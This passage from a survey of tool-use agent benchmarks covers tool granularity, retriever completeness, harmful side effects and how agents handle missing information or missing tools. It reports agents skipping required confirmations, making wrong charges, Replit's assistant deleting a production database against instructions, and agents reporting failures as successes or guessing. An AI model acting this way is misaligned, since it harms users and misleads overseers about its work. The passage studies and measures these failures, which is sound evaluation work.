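Developers can also change how they divide the same functions into tools. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 tasks for sensors, robots and other devices. It offered the same functions as eight to ten narrow tools, four broader ones, two, or a single tool that did everything. Nine small models that run on local hardware attempted every task three times with each version.

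| Number of tools | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Four tools worked best for eight of the nine models. Having fewer tools means each call needs more arguments, while having more gives the model more choices and often requires more calls. The argument scores should be compared cautiously across versions because each version required different calls. Larger models may be less sensitive to how functions are divided among tools.

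In a system with a retriever, the way developers divide functions into tools would also affect a benchmark's completeness score. If a request needs eight narrow tools and the retriever finds each with an independent probability of 0.9, it finds the full set 43% of the time. With three broader tools, it finds the full set 73% of the time, provided that their more general descriptions are as easy to match.

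### Harmful side effects

An agent can complete a task and still do damage. τ-bench catches many such cases because any wrong change to the database makes the task fail. But as Yao and colleagues note, an agent passes if it processes the correct return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires. MCP-Atlas scores only the facts in the final answer, so an agent that also deleted a file could still pass.

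Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the full record of each run on the airline tasks for rule violations. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most accurate agent on the Princeton leaderboard complied in 98% of cases. At 1,000 tasks a day, the remaining 2% would be 20 violations. The researchers keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. They cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

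*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two properties for agents that act on outside systems: recoverability and governability. A tool-use benchmark could test recoverability by checking whether the agent can undo a wrong call. An agent that notices a mistaken booking and cancels it is safer than one that reports it as a success, though both may fail the original task.

### Missing information and missing tools

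Most of the retrieval benchmarks assume the request contains everything the agent needs. Du and colleagues, for example, dropped Tsinghua ToolBench requests that lacked details such as a phone number. A real assistant should ask for the missing details, but a benchmark with one fixed message and no simulated user can't reward this.

τ-Knowledge does have a simulated user, and its agents often guessed instead of asking. In one task, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus without naming a type of account. Many agents assumed that the customer meant credit cards. Inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions together accounted for about 23% of failures.

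The retrieval benchmarks also seldom test what an agent does when no suitable tool exists. APIBench and ToolRet pair every request with a correct tool. The original ToolBench rules were far too lenient in giving credit for declining. StableToolBench removed the unsolvable requests, so it can't reward a justified refusal. In τ-Knowledge, two of the 97 tasks check that the agent doesn't invent information missing from the documents.

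CAR-bench tests both situations separately. Its "hallucination" tasks lack a necessary tool or piece of information, so the agent should admit that it can't do what the user wants. Its "disambiguation" tasks require the agent to resolve an unclear request, either by asking the user or looking for the answer on its own. The table gives pass^3 in percent.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Hallucination tasks | Disambiguation tasks |
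|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 48 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 60 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 57 | 42 |

Opus leads by 14 points on ordinary tasks but trails GPT-5 by 12 points on tasks where something is missing. A ranking based only on solvable requests would not show the second result.

Declining is harder when a retriever has filled the prompt with plausible tools. Researchers could test this by deleting the correct tools from the collection and running the same requests again. They would also need to score the runs where the correct tools are available, because otherwise an agent that always declined would get a perfect score. The right response depends on why the tool is missing. If the retriever didn't return it, the agent should search again, and if it doesn't exist, the agent should say so.
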